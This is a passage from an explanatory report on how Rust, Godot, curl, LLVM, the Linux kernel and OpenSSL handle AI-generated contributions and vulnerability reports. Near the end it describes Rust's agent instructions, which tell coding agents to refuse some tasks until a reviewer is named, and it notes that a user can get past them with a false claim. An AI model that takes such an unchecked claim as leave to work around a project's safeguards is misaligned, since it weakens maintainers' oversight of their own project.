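Rust also had to decide when code counts as an AI's work, which ESLint left open by using the word "primarily". Under Rust's rule, text generated by an LLM remains LLM-created no matter how much a person edits it. This is clearer than ESLint's wording, but it can produce odd results. A contributor who finds a bug's cause alone and has an LLM write the fix must disclose that, while one who rewrites an agent's solution from scratch doesn't have to disclose anything. The rule is easier to apply than one based on effort, but reviewers still have to find out who did the thinking because the rule depends only on who wrote the text.

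### A limit on how much generated code Rust merges

Rust doesn't want generated code to take over the project without anybody deciding that it should, even if every generated change is good. If LLMs created more than half of the pull requests merged in a six-week period, Rust stops merging new ones for at least ten days and until the share falls below half. The pause is mandatory, but the policy only "strongly" suggests using software to do the counting. Without such software, somebody has to notice that the project has exceeded the limit.

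Suppose Rust merges 100 pull requests a week, 52 of them created by LLMs. Over six weeks, that is 312 out of 600, or 52%, and the pause begins. Rust still merges 48 human-written pull requests a week. After one week, 52 LLM-created pull requests have dropped out of the six-week window without being replaced, so the share falls to 260 out of 548, or 47%. This is below half, but the pause lasts another three days because the minimum is ten days.

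A larger share would take longer to bring down. If LLMs had created 70 of every 100, the pause would last about 24 days.

A pause only stops generated changes from being merged, so contributors can still send them and reviewers can still read them. In the first example, about 74 generated changes would pile up in ten days. If reviewers approved them all and merged them the moment the pause ended, the share would return to 52% and a new pause would begin. The limit therefore can't hold down the amount of generated code for long unless people also change what they do. Rust intends the pause as a time to discuss how the experiment is going and whether it still includes contributors who don't use LLMs.

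The limit does nothing about the queue of pull requests waiting for review. If reviewers rejected a thousand bad submissions, the share of AI-written code would stay the same. Undisclosed AI work would also count as human, so the true share could go well past half without the maintainers knowing.

### Why Rust chose conditions over a ban

Nelson says Rust didn't ban LLMs or allow every use that seems helpful because nobody there has the authority to do either. Some projects have a leader who can settle the matter in a sentence, and Nelson quotes Zig's ban as an example. At Rust, the teams have to agree. Some members find AI valuable, while others believe it does so much damage to society and the climate that no use is acceptable. Either policy would have needed the consent of both groups.

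Both groups wanted Rust to keep training experts and to be a place where people feel welcome. They also accepted that many people hate reading generated text and that many others learn a lot with an LLM's help. Based on these points, the policy lets people experiment with LLMs and leaves the review of generated code to reviewers who volunteer for it.

DeVault (2026), in *Add an LLM policy for rust-lang/rust*, quotes the conditions the drafters set for comments on the proposal in May. Commenters could not bring up AI's environmental impact, its long-term social or economic effects, the copyright status of its output, or moral judgments about the people who use it. These limits probably kept the discussion manageable, and less than four months passed between the proposal and the announcement. But they also excluded the grounds on which some members oppose AI altogether. The five teams agreed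 on how to run a repository, and Nelson says the policy isn't Rust's official position on LLMs.

Rust expects to revise the rules. Correcting a typo takes one ordinary approval, but adding or removing a rule takes two approvals from each of the five teams, and no outstanding objections from any of them. Somebody who belongs to two teams can count toward both. The five teams can agree to abolish the policy, and Rust's leadership council can do so on evidence that the policy is actively harming the project. If Rust sets up a project-wide committee on LLMs, that committee's rules will take priority.

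### Godot's trouble with newcomers

At Godot, the pressure for new rules came from the people reviewing newcomers' code. On 17 February 2026 Rémi Verschelde, one of the engine's main maintainers, wrote on Bluesky that AI slop was wearing the team down. According to PC Gamer's *Open-source game engine Godot is drowning in 'AI slop' code contributions*, he said that they now had to question every newcomer's pull request, several times a day. They had to ask whether a person had written at least part of the code, whether that person understood it, and whether they had tested it or the test results were made up.

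Mistakes had become harder to respond to as well. A beginner who misunderstands the engine deserves patient help, and Godot's maintainers spend a lot of time giving it, but that help may be wasted if an AI made the mistake. When maintainers asked suspicious-looking contributors whether they had used AI, the contributors all said they had used it only for the description, because their English was bad. Some were surely telling the truth, but the maintainers couldn't tell which ones, and pressing further would have insulted those who had answered honestly.

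Godot already required contributors to disclose AI use, but many ignored the rule, according to PCGamesN's *A recent rise in "AI slop" code submissions is "draining and demoralizing"*. Verschelde found it "horribly ironic" to use AI to detect AI. He thought leaving GitHub might deter people who only want a more impressive profile there, but Godot might also lose good contributors. He disliked making it harder to join, though he thought Godot might have no choice. The only solution he considered workable was more donations, so that Godot could pay more maintainers to deal with the slop.

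In June he had to answer the opposite complaint, that Godot was too lenient. Outlook Respawn's *Godot Draws Clear Line on AI-Assisted Contributions* (2026) reports his count that 47 of about 3,700 pull requests merged over the last two release cycles had disclosed AI use. Some of the 47 were his own experiments.

These figures suggest that Godot had little to lose from stricter rules, since little of the work it accepted came from contributors who disclosed using AI. They don't show how much AI work Godot received, because they exclude rejected slop and undisclosed AI use. Verschelde also said that maintainers automatically trust a pull request less and examine it more closely when it discloses AI use. That is a sensible way to review code, but it gives contributors another reason not to disclose.

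### Human authors and a trial period

On 30 June Godot announced that it would require people to write all code themselves. AI may help only with menial jobs such as completing a line or finding and replacing text, and contributors must disclose even that. Godot already banned autonomous agents and "vibe coding", in which a person lets an AI write code without reading or understanding it. People caught doing either are still automatically banned from the repository. Contributors can't use generated text to talk to maintainers, and a person must review and approve every pull request before it is merged.

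Godot's earlier *Pull request rules and guidelines* discouraged AI but banned only contributions made entirely by it. A contributor could have an LLM write a large feature, then check and improve the code themselves, disclose what they had done, and still be within the rules. Under the new policy, checking code that an LLM wrote is no longer enough to make it acceptable.

A second rule applies whether or not a contributor uses AI. Contributors with three or fewer merged pull requests need the maintainers' explicit permission before they add a feature or substantially reorganize existing code. They can fix bugs and improve the documentation without asking.

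The backlog helps explain why Godot included people who don't use AI. OpenNET's *В игровом движке Godot запретят приём изменений, сгенерированных при помощи AI*, a Russian news report on the announcement, reports more than five thousand open pull requests. At the rate implied by Verschelde's figures, Godot would need between two and three release cycles to merge that many, even if nobody sent another. Godot says it was short of reviewers before the flood of AI work but had managed to ignore the problem until then.

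Godot's case for human authors is mostly about those reviewers. Reading other people's code is tedious, and they do much of it in their free time. Godot says they find it rewarding when they feel they are teaching somebody who may one day become a maintainer. If the feedback goes to a machine, the reviewer has done the tedious work and nobody has learned from it. Zig's team defends its ban by pointing to the time it invests in newcomers, and Godot adds that reviewers have to want to do the work.

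Godot also argues that LLMs can't learn from specific feedback, which is only partly true in practice. A maintainer can write a correction into a project's instruction file, and agents that read the file will follow it later, but this doesn't give Godot another maintainer. The person running the agent might learn from the review and become one, and Godot's argument is weaker when that person reads the comments and revises the code themselves. Godot responds that it can't trust heavy users of AI to understand their code well enough to fix it.

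### Which of Godot's rules are in force

In June, Godot wrote that it would amend its rules "shortly", and by early December it had done so for AI. Indie Tooling's *GameMaker adopts Godot's rules for AI contributions* (2026) describes a rules page that bans generated discussion, pull requests submitted by agents, substantial pieces of generated code, and generated documentation, images and sound. Contributors must disclose any part of their work that they didn't fully write. Maintainers don't have to review AI-assisted pull requests, and Godot can restrict or ban people who keep sending low-effort work.

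The finished rules are slightly milder than the announcement in one respect. Changes of 15 lines or fewer count as trivial, and longer ones are judged case by case. GamesRadar+'s *Game engine behind iconic indie games like Undertale enforces new AI guidelines* also attributes this threshold to Godot. The rules allow code completion if the result matches what the contributor would have typed.

It is less clear whether the limit on newcomers has taken effect. Godot announced it as a definite change, but Indie Tooling's description of the amended page doesn't mention it.

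### Two different tests for contributors

The table sets Rust's policy beside Godot's rules, including the limit on newcomers as Godot announced it.

| | Rust | Godot |
|---|---|---|
| Larger pieces of generated code | Allowed with a willing reviewer, tests and disclosure, but not where soundness depends on them | Banned |
| Small generated changes | Allowed with disclosure if there is practically only one way to write them | Up to 15 lines counts as trivial |
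| Generated descriptions and replies | Banned, apart from marked quotations | Banned |
| Machine translation | Allowed with disclosure, preferably beside the original | Allowed if a person wrote the original |
| Generated documentation | Banned, apart from trivial changes | Banned |
| Large changes by newcomers who don't use AI | No extra condition in the AI policy | Permission required |

Godot and Rust define a small change differently. Godot's 15-line threshold is easy to check, but a one-line change to a game engine's physics can do more damage than 50 lines of routine setup. Rust considers a change trivial if the code couldn't reasonably have looked any different, so correcting a misspelling is trivial and a clever three-line optimization isn't. Rust's definition is a better guide to how much the AI contributed, but reviewers can disagree about which changes meet it.

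For anything larger, Rust wants authors to show that they understand the code, which a reviewer can test to some extent by asking questions. Godot wants authors to have written the code themselves, which reviewers can't confidently tell from reading it, as ESLint found. Godot doesn't have to be right every time, though, since it can turn down a pull request simply because nobody has time for it, while ESLint owed each honest contributor a payment.

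Godot's limit on newcomers doesn't depend on who wrote the code, since GitHub shows how many of a person's pull requests a project has merged. But AI has also made a record of small fixes faster to build up. At three hours each, four bug fixes used to take a newcomer 12 hours. With an agent they might take a few minutes, while the maintainers would still spend about two hours reviewing them, at half an hour each. Somebody who wants to add a large feature could send four small fixes first, lengthening the queue that the limit is meant to shorten. Godot's ban on agents is supposed to prevent this, but to enforce it maintainers again have to guess who wrote the code.

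The two policies also burden different people. Rust's policy adds no requirements for contributors who don't use LLMs. Those who do have to find a reviewer and write more tests, and the reviewers who volunteer have to understand the resulting code. Godot's policy spares reviewers more work, but it shifts some of the burden to honest newcomers, who now have to ask before offering a feature, even if they have a good one ready.

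### How each project finds a breach

Rust admits that it can't enforce many of its rules. It aims to remove "plausible deniability", so that people must either follow the policy or break it on purpose. The pull request form will ask whether the contributor used an LLM. Anyone who wants to hide their LLM use will have to lie or delete the question, and reviewers may close a pull request without discussion if the question is missing. Lying breaks Rust's code of conduct and leads to a warning the first time and possibly a ban after that. For other breaches, reviewers usually explain what to fix, or close the pull request if the problem is serious.

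Rust doesn't require reviewers to look for hidden AI use and tells them not to "play detective". They may close a pull request that is obviously generated. The signs Rust lists include a description that doesn't match the code and the useless `git diff --check` that Nelson complained about. After Nelson's announcement, someone joked in the discussion thread *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy* that reviewers would need a new signal now that the secret was out.

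Godot's maintainers rely on disclosure and their own suspicions, and the penalties are heavier. Anyone they catch using an agent or vibe coding is automatically banned from the repository. The threat of a ban deters people who value their account, but a wrong accusation also does more harm than it would if the maintainers only closed the pull request.

### Honest contributors under suspicion

Rust's policy warns that writing style is not evidence of LLM use, and that people are most likely to falsely accuse non-native English speakers, neurodivergent people and those who explain too much. Reviewers who suspect a breach but aren't sure should contact the moderators privately rather than accuse anyone publicly. They also may not harass anyone for having used an LLM. A similar rule could have helped ESLint's maintainers deal with the strangers who searched their pull requests for AI use.

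Rust's own list of obvious signs doesn't entirely fit this advice. One of them is a description that names the exact tests the contributor ran, which Rust considers noise because its automated checks run those tests anyway. But Godot's guidelines have asked contributors to explain how they tested a change and to give the results. Rust's reviewers could therefore mistake a pull request for AI-generated work when it came from a careful person who learned to write them at Godot. The harm should be limited, since Rust's suggested message for closing such a pull request invites the sender to open others.

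Godot's announcement has no comparable advice on avoiding mistakes. In the forum thread *Changes to Godot Contribution Policies*, one user argued against relying on AI checkers because they tend to flag any code that looks clean and organized. Another thought detection was irrelevant, because Godot wants to build up people and an LLM can't become one. That explains why Godot prefers human work, but it doesn't help someone whose work a maintainer mistakes for an AI's.

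Both projects accept machine translation, so contributors can write in their own language. Rust prefers that they include the original next to the English version, because a translation can introduce misunderstandings that another reader may be able to correct. Some people told Verschelde that they had used AI for the description because of their English. Under either policy, they could translate a description they wrote themselves, but they couldn't have an LLM write it for them.

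The limits on newcomers are harder to reconcile with both projects' wish to welcome them. Rust offers a mentoring channel, which newcomers who write their own code don't need. Godot concedes that it is adding barriers, but says it doesn't want to cut off its supply of future maintainers, so bug fixes and documentation stay open to everyone. Beginners who start with small repairs will hardly notice the change. It will matter more to experienced programmers who have never contributed to Godot and want to share a feature they built for their own game.

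Rust's rules also affect people who find typing painful. In the discussion thread, a user with repetitive strain injuries in both wrists asked about speech recognition and AI code completion. Someone replied that speech recognition should be fine without disclosure. Completion falls under the ordinary rules, so contributors have to disclose even trivial suggestions they accept, which the same person thought probably went too far. Godot's rule on completion would be easier for this user to follow.

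The angriest objection in the thread came from a contributor with more than 100 pull requests to Rust over more than ten years. This person said LLMs had improved their work, yet when they asked for a review, somebody moved the request to the mentoring channel, which they called "extremely patronizing". Another participant sympathized, but pointed out that the contributor had managed without LLMs for most of that time and asked them to avoid generating code with them while Rust worked out its approach.

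That reply is stricter than the policy, which lets this contributor send generated code as soon as a reviewer agrees. It also doesn't address the claim that the work is now better. The contributor has a point, because a reviewer can learn far more about a pull request from a decade of good work than from whether an LLM was involved. Rust does tell newcomers to expect more scrutiny than people who have earned reviewers' trust. But it exempts only members of its organization from the ban on soundness-critical code, and everyone must find a reviewer first.

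### What has happened since

The Rust Project has since turned its policy into rules for coding agents. Its *Agent instructions* forbid an agent to change anything intended for the repository until the user names a person who has agreed to review the work. If a fix might affect soundness, the agent may write a test that exposes the bug but must then stop. It must also refuse to write the pull request description or the disclosure.

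An agent can't check whether the reviewer really agreed. A sentence such as "John Doe is reviewing this" satisfies the instructions, so a user willing to lie can get past them in seconds. The instructions should work better on people who never read the policy, since the agent will stop and explain it to them. Rust also tells agents not to add themselves as co-authors. A co-author line might have exposed some careless users, as the Bitcoin Core developers noticed, but Rust prefers an explanation in the contributor's own words.

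Rust has planned a survey of maintainers and recent contributors, and its members are watching to see whether people who use LLMs learn anything and contribute again. Their findings, if published, could help test Cro's belief that AI users are a bad bet. However, people in Rust's experiment must first find a willing reviewer, so they will probably be more committed than the average AI user.

The size of Godot's backlog before the change is a starting point for comparison. A shorter queue would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show which rule had helped. The limit on newcomers could reduce the number of large submissions even if the AI rules made no difference, and extra reviewers could shorten the queue even if neither rule had any effect.

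On 1 December 2026 another game engine, GameMaker, adopted Godot's AI rules, with the same four bans and 15-line threshold. GameMaker's users can read and modify its code under the company's terms. GamesRadar+ reports that Russell Kay, who runs GameMaker, hopes the rules will protect the engine's quality and bring some consistency to the industry. Kay calls them provisional and expects to change them as contributors respond.

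## How curl removed payment for vulnerability reports, and what followed

The curl project had paid for security reports since 2019, but stopped at the end of January 2026 to discourage careless and invented reports, many of them written with AI. By April the invented ones had nearly disappeared, but accurate ones, also written with AI, were arriving faster than the team could comfortably handle.

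curl transfers data over the internet. A programmer can download a file with a one-line command, and other programs can do the same through curl's library, libcurl. It grew out of a tool of about 100 lines that Rafael Sagula, a Brazilian student, put online in November 1996. Daniel Stenberg used that tool to fetch exchange rates for a chat bot, took over its development and still has the final say. Stenberg estimates that libcurl now has thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, fridges and much else. No company or foundation owns the project.

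### How the bounty worked

Anyone who thought they had found a security flaw in curl could report it on HackerOne, a website where projects receive such reports privately. The report went to a few trusted people, and the curl project, in *Reporting vulnerabilities*, asked everyone involved to keep it secret until the official announcement.

The security team then investigated whether the flaw was real and how much harm it could do. If it was real but not serious, the team fixed it in public like any other bug, without mentioning security, so that the fix got some testing before the next release. Stenberg writes that curl normally releases a new version every eight weeks and publishes most vulnerabilities on release day.

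Only confirmed vulnerabilities earned rewards. According to Chiang's summary of Stenberg's closure announcement, rewards totaled more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. The average reward was at least $1,149, over eleven times the smallest award from ESLint's contributor pool.

### Why a false report takes so long to disprove

In July 2025, curl's security team had seven members. According to Stenberg, each report occupied three or four of them for half an hour to three hours each. A single report could therefore take 1.5 to 12 hours of the team's time, whether or not it was valid.

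The blog post *OpenSourceShit Part 1* describes a false report about curl's support for HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's main protocol. The report included a record of a debugging session and the contents of the processor's registers, the sort of evidence an expert would supply, but the function it claimed was flawed has never existed in curl.

The team could settle that one by searching for the function's name. Dismissing a report about code that does exist takes much longer. Someone has to follow what the code does with the described input and settings, possibly on an operating system they don't use, and check whether the documentation already warns about the result. The sender only has to describe one way to cause harm, while the team has to be confident that it wouldn't work. If they dismiss a report too soon, they may leave a real vulnerability in software that runs on billions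 of devices.

Curl did not have this trouble with pull requests. According to Chiang, Stenberg's explanation is that nobody needs to look at a pull request until it has passed all 200 of the project's automated jobs. Automated checks can't be the whole explanation, because ESLint runs them too, but curl's are unusually demanding. They reject functions that are too complicated, and they rerun tests with a failure forced once at each step that could fail. Tests like these can't judge a written description of an attack.

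### The fall in confirmed reports

In the bounty's early years, the curl team confirmed more than 15% of reports as vulnerabilities, but from 2025 it confirmed fewer than 5%. If each report takes five hours of the team's time, the time spent per confirmed vulnerability rose from about 33 hours to at least 100.

Stenberg blamed a surge in AI slop that began in late 2024 and got much worse in 2025. He also said that reports that weren't obviously slop had become worse, and he seems to have been right. *OpenSourceShit Part 1* puts slop at roughly 20% of submissions by mid-2025. If the other 80% had been as good as before, the team would still have confirmed about 12% of all reports. Some of the other bad reports may also have come from AI without anybody recognizing it.

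In January 2026 the team received seven reports within sixteen hours. Some described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability. Stenberg wrote in an email quoted in ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions* (2026) that dealing with them "took a good while". The total for the year had already reached twenty. He wrote that the main goal of ending the bounty was to "remove the incentive for people to submit crap". He hoped people would still report real vulnerabilities without being paid.

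For a rough estimate of that incentive, suppose someone can generate a report in five minutes and it has a 1% chance of being right. At the bounty's average reward, each report would be worth about $11.50 to the sender, or $138 for an hour's work. The twelve reports sent in that hour would create 60 hours of work for the team, at five hours each.

The project also no longer helps people collect rewards from anyone else for curl flaws, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*.

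Stenberg had already tried shaming people who sent false reports. He mocked one on the social network Mastodon, and the two had a long discussion in which the person said the episode had ruined their professional life. Stenberg came to think that many such people are misled and might learn from the experience, but he still considered public ridicule one of the better ways to get the message across. Ending the payments at least affected everyone equally and didn't require the team to decide who had acted in bad faith.

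### From bad reports to too many good ones

When the bounty ended, curl also moved its security reports from HackerOne to GitHub. Stenberg (2026) called the move a mistake in *curl security moves again*. GitHub emailed the full text of secret reports, which could leak, and the team could not publish the reports it rejected. On 1 March curl returned to HackerOne, but it still did not pay for reports.

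In the 13 March 2026 issue of his newsletter, *Daniel's week*, Stenberg wrote that slop "may" have become less common and that no reporter had complained about the missing reward. He was more definite in the 20 March issue about the drop in obvious slop. On 3 April, in a statement quoted by Willison, he described the incoming reports as a "plain security report tsunami" and said he was spending hours a day on them.

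On 22 April Stenberg wrote that slop was no longer a problem. Almost every report now involved AI, but most were very good, and the team was confirming 15% to 16% of them. Reports were also arriving at about twice the 2025 rate.

For every 100 reports the curl team received in 2025, it now received 200. It confirmed about 31 vulnerabilities among those 200, compared with fewer than five among the earlier 100. The number of reports that were not vulnerabilities also rose, from between 95 and 100 to about 169. Many of these described ordinary bugs, so the team had reason to read them carefully. According to a later count by Stenberg, ordinary bugs made up about 43% of all reports in 2026.

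An accurate report also takes more work than a false one, because the team has to deal with the vulnerability after confirming it. Somebody has to write a fix, find out which version introduced the fault, explain the danger to users in a public advisory, and discuss all of this with the person who reported it.

Even deciding whether a report describes a vulnerability can be difficult. According to his newsletter of 18 April, Stenberg confirmed a seventh vulnerability for the next release one Friday that month, then changed his mind and called it "just a bug".

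By late May curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that he spent almost all his days on the reports and that his wife had voiced concern about his working hours for the first time. The team could have ignored the reports, but it felt responsible for software it had helped put on so many devices.

### Whether ending the bounty improved the reports

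Stenberg credits changes in tooling, rather than the end of the bounty, for the better reports. When someone asked online why the reports had suddenly improved in March, he replied under his username, bagder, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". In his May newsletter, he also attributed the growing number of vulnerabilities to better AI tools for analyzing code.

Stenberg asked about the improvement on Mastodon, and people from 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they had noticed it too. Curl's decision can't have caused the improvement in those projects. Stenberg called the poll unscientific. People who had noticed nothing had less reason to answer, and the result is a list of project names with no figures for how much each project's reports had changed.

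On 25 February, before curl returned to HackerOne, Stenberg wrote that the flow of reports had "dried out substantially" since the bounty ended a few weeks earlier. Better tools would probably not have reduced the number of reports, so the loss of the reward is a likely cause. Stenberg also suggested that some senders hadn't yet worked out where to send reports after the move to GitHub.

Ending the bounty probably reduced careless reports in February, while better tools explain most of what happened from March on. These tools could also have reduced slop without making anybody more careful. People who ask an AI model to find a flaw and forward its answer may check it no more than they did in 2025, but the answer is now much more likely to be right.

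Comparing curl with projects that kept paying for reports through the spring of 2026 would be useful. If sloppy reports to those projects fell just as quickly, curl's bounty made little difference. The comparison would have to account for how badly each project was affected at the start, since Stenberg wrote in January that curl seemed to get more sloppy reports than the average open source project.

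People still reported real vulnerabilities during the months without a bounty. Some had reasons other than money. Engineers at Aisle, a company with AI tools for finding flaws, account for 35 published curl vulnerabilities over about a year, and the company has written about this on its blog. Others want public recognition. One reporter appealed to MITRE, which helps run the worldwide list of known vulnerabilities, after curl declined to list a bug that could cause harm only under very unlikely conditions. MITRE asked curl for its reasons three times between February and June before agreeing with the team.

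### A month off and public reports

curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports for the whole of July 2026, except from customers with paid support contracts. People could still send ordinary issues and pull requests. The maintainers called it the "summer of bliss", and within days they felt relieved. They went back to reviewing features that had been waiting and improving the documentation. Stenberg thought it was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. It didn't bring in any new support customers, though, so companies that use curl apparently weren't worried enough to pay.

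Reports resumed on 3 August, and the team was soon under pressure again. On 15 September it received a report of one of curl's worst flaws in years. Luna Tong at Anthropic had found it with the company's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open source code for vulnerabilities. Under rare conditions, the flaw could let a malicious server run its own code on a computer that was uploading a file. The team brought the next release forward to 14 October and also fixed 21 less serious vulnerabilities in it.

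Stenberg rejects the advice to "ignore the slop", which he often hears from people who object to AI, because a vulnerability endangers users however someone found it. He also no longer thinks "slop" is the right word for these reports, since they are usually accurate, though much too long.

Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low and medium severity vulnerabilities publicly on GitHub. High and critical ones still go privately to HackerOne. If someone sends a less serious report there, the team asks them to resubmit it publicly. The change affects most reports, since more than 90% of submissions over the last few years could quickly be rated below high.

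Stenberg called the change a survival strategy. Each report still takes as much work, but outsiders can now help to assess it, check the fix and look for similar mistakes nearby. Attackers can also read the reports, which gives them more time to exploit a flaw before a fixed version is released. The team accepts this risk for flaws that can do only limited harm. It has also become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. It can't dismiss the whole category, because a reporter could appeal and have someone else add the flaw to the public list.

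The first large test came on 5 November, when OSS Scanner sent the project 45 suspected vulnerabilities in one email. curl had asked to join the service, and Stenberg spread the reports over several days to make them easier on the team. This is how the maintainers judged them:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

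The proposed fix in the last of these would have created the vulnerability it was meant to remove. But 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem, a much higher share than among the reports to curl's bounty in 2025. The AI was much better at finding mistakes than at judging whether they could harm anyone, which Stenberg says human reporters are also bad at. The maintainers had to make that judgment for all 45 reports, and eleven of the bugs still needed fixing when he wrote about the results.

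### What curl asks of people who use AI

Security reports also prompted curl's first written policy on AI. In *AI guidelines*, Stenberg (2025) asked the project's mailing list for help with the policy that May, citing the growing amount of slop in vulnerability reports.

Stenberg's later guide to good reports is mostly about saving the team time. It rarely matters to the team whether a person or an AI found the flaw, but a person should write the first paragraph and explain in a few sentences what is wrong and what harm it does. Anyone who can't do this doesn't understand the flaw well enough to report it. The report should include a small program that triggers the flaw and, if possible, a proposed fix, and the sender should stay available to answer questions. Stenberg says that producing a working demonstration used to be a really complicated part of a reporter's job, but with AI it now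 takes a prompt or two.

In *A human in control*, published in June, Stenberg (2026) set out a position on code between those of people who let agents merge unread code and people who reject anything to do with AI. Contributors may use AI for part of the work, but humans decide on everything that curl merges. AI reviewers often find another fault or two after human reviewers have no more objections, but humans are better at keeping a change in line with the project's design. He considers it rude to post a long AI-generated text in a discussion. Contributors are much freer under this approach than at Godot, and Stenberg's statement doesn't require them to find a reviewer first, as Rust does.

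When ESLint closed its contributor pool in November, Gooding listed curl among the projects "tightening contribution rules" but didn't identify curl's rule in the article's summary. Gooding most likely meant the end of the bounty, which Chiang named as curl's restriction six days later, noting that pull requests remained open. The October change was more recent, but it made most reports public without limiting who could send them. Both changes applied to security reports rather than code.

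### Two different reasons to stop paying

curl and ESLint both stopped paying outsiders in 2026 because of AI, but for different reasons. curl wanted fewer bad submissions. ESLint was happy to have the submissions but couldn't tell which people had earned the money.

Under the bounty, curl's team could examine curl to find out whether a reported flaw was real and how serious it was, without asking how the reporter had worked. Suppose one person reported a flaw after studying the code for a week, and the same kind of flaw in a different part of curl was reported by someone who had asked an agent ten minutes earlier. If both flaws were real, the team could pay both people. Under ESLint's rule, only the first person would have earned an award, even if their fixes were equally good.

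Curl's original problem shrank as AI models improved, because more of the reports were true and more came with a demonstration that the team could run. At ESLint, better models only made generated code harder to recognize. Demonstrations couldn't help there, because nobody doubted that the fixes worked.

Bringing the bounty back could still be difficult. By November 2026, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year. At the old average, rewards for all of them would have come to at least $93,000, almost as much as the minimum curl says it paid over the bounty's nearly seven years. The total might have been lower, since most of the flaws were minor and some came from scans that curl had asked for. But money would also attract more reports to a team that already can't keep up, and curl now says in its disclosure policy that it never offers rewards. Google also paused a bug bounty in October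 2026.

More money and more reviewers would help curl check whether reported flaws are real, but wouldn't solve ESLint's problem if it reopened the pool. Zakas wrote in the closing announcement that it's not yet clear whether people who contribute with AI will become as dedicated as those who wrote their own code. If they do, ESLint might have less reason to care whether contributors use AI.

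## Disclosure rules, votes and access limits in other projects

The compiler toolkit LLVM and the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, both accept AI-generated code if the person who submits it understands it and takes responsibility for it. Acceptance doesn't depend on how much of the work the contributor did personally, so maintainers can avoid the question that ended ESLint's contributor pool. They may still want to know how a change was made, and the kernel's developers argued from July to October 2026 over whether to keep asking contributors about this.

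### LLVM's "human in the loop"

LLVM's maintainers had always received some "nuisance contributions" and had managed without a formal rule, but during 2025 they received more and more that were made with LLMs, according to *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*, the change that introduced a rule.

LLVM lets contributors use any tool, but they must read and check everything it produces before asking anyone else to look at it. They must also be able to answer questions during review. The policy bans agents and automated reviewers that post without a person's approval.

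LLVM expects the benefit of a change to outweigh the work of reviewing it, and calls a change that falls short "extractive". A maintainer who suspects a change is extractive pastes a standard reply asking the sender to justify it. The sender can make the change smaller, simpler or more useful. One of LLVM's examples of a good contribution includes a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether an optimization changes what a program does. If the sender doesn't improve the change enough, moderators can lock the conversation. A maintainer can therefore reject a 5,000-line change because it would take too long to review, without having to show that an AI wrote it.

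LLVM sends newcomers an automatic greeting and advises them to start with something small enough to understand fully. They can't use AI to fix a "good first issue". Like Matplotlib, LLVM keeps those issues for people who want to learn.

LLVM also asks contributors to label changes that contain a substantial amount of generated content. The label is meant to help reviewers, not to record which parts of LLVM came from an AI. A reviewer who is told that an LLM wrote the tests knows to check whether they repeat a mistake in the code, but learns little if the contributor only names the model. The kernel developer Jori Koolstra similarly said that what matters is what the LLM was used for, in a discussion quoted by Stoakes (2026) in *Re*.

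### Why the kernel dropped its label

The Linux kernel's first written rules on AI came with version 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). Developers who had help from an AI were supposed to add an "Assisted-by" line to their patches, naming the tool and model. In July, Brauner (2026) shortened the line to "Assisted-by: LLM" in *coding-assistants*, because the model's name gave AI companies free advertising and reviewers almost no useful information.

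On 8 October about 30 senior developers met in Prague and agreed to drop the shorter label as well, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026). Only 1,884 of the 18,533 changes made so far for version 7.3, about 10%, had the label. Dave Airlie, who maintains the kernel's graphics code, guessed that roughly 90% of contributors now use LLMs.

Suppose the same share holds for patches and every label is truthful. Of 100 patches, 90 involved AI, and 10 of those have the label. Of the 90 patches without it, 80 also involved AI, or 89%. A reviewer who sees no label therefore learns almost nothing, because the chance that the patch involved AI was already 90%.

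Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior maintainer, had objected to an earlier proposal to remove the labels, saying in a message quoted in *Re* that they already helped with many patches in his parts of the kernel. By October he supported removal, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules*. Some contributors had never read the rule, while others didn't disclose because they feared a backlash. ESLint's contributors could lose a payment by being honest, but the kernel's experience suggests that disclosure can fail even when no money is at stake.

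Laurent Pinchart, a kernel developer, wanted a replacement rule. He argued that a rule tells people what the project expects even if some ignore it, and he worried that contributors would now push back when a maintainer asked about AI. Linus Torvalds, Linux's creator and lead developer, told him to stop using compilers and write in assembler, the language closest to machine instructions.

By early November, *AI Coding Assistants* in the Linux kernel documentation no longer mentioned the label. Contributors must still review all generated code and personally add a "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that they have the right to submit it. An AI agent must never add that line. The kernel's separate guidelines on generated content also call for disclosure, as Pinchart (2026) pointed out in *Re* in July. The October proposal did not change those guidelines, and participants at the Prague meeting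 suggested that people explain how they made a patch in its cover letter, the email that introduces it.

A newcomer who finds a bug with an AI assistant therefore has to do more than disclose the AI use. The assistant has to try to reproduce any bug that isn't trivial, write a fix, test it, and state what it couldn't test. The person then checks the result and submits it. These steps give a reviewer more evidence than the old label did, since a program that triggers the bug is evidence whether or not the contributor was honest about using AI.

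### OpenSSL's legal problem

Copyright gives OpenSSL, a library that many programs use to encrypt their connections, a different reason to ask about AI. Its contributors sign an agreement that gives the project the legal right to use their work. The agreement was based on the assumption that the signer was the author. If an AI wrote the code, it isn't settled who holds the copyright, if anyone does, so the contributor may be granting rights they don't have.

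In June 2026 OpenSSL (2026) therefore added clauses on AI to the agreement. Anyone who uses AI for a "non-trivial" part of a contribution must both sign the new version and add an "Assisted-by" line to each change. Under OpenSSL's policy, meaningful code, logic or documentation counts as non-trivial, but a single line completed by a tool doesn't.

A newcomer who uses AI this way must sign a contributor agreement before OpenSSL can accept the fix. According to OpenSSL's *Contributor Agreements*, an employer's signature doesn't replace the contributor's own. Existing contributors who don't use AI can keep the old agreement.

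Here the disclosure is useful even if it doesn't indicate the quality of the code, because the project can use it to work out which agreement to look for. Careful review can't replace it, since a reviewer can't find out who owns the copyright by reading the code. The new clauses don't settle the copyright question either, and they do nothing about contributors who hide their AI use.

### Eight proposals at Debian

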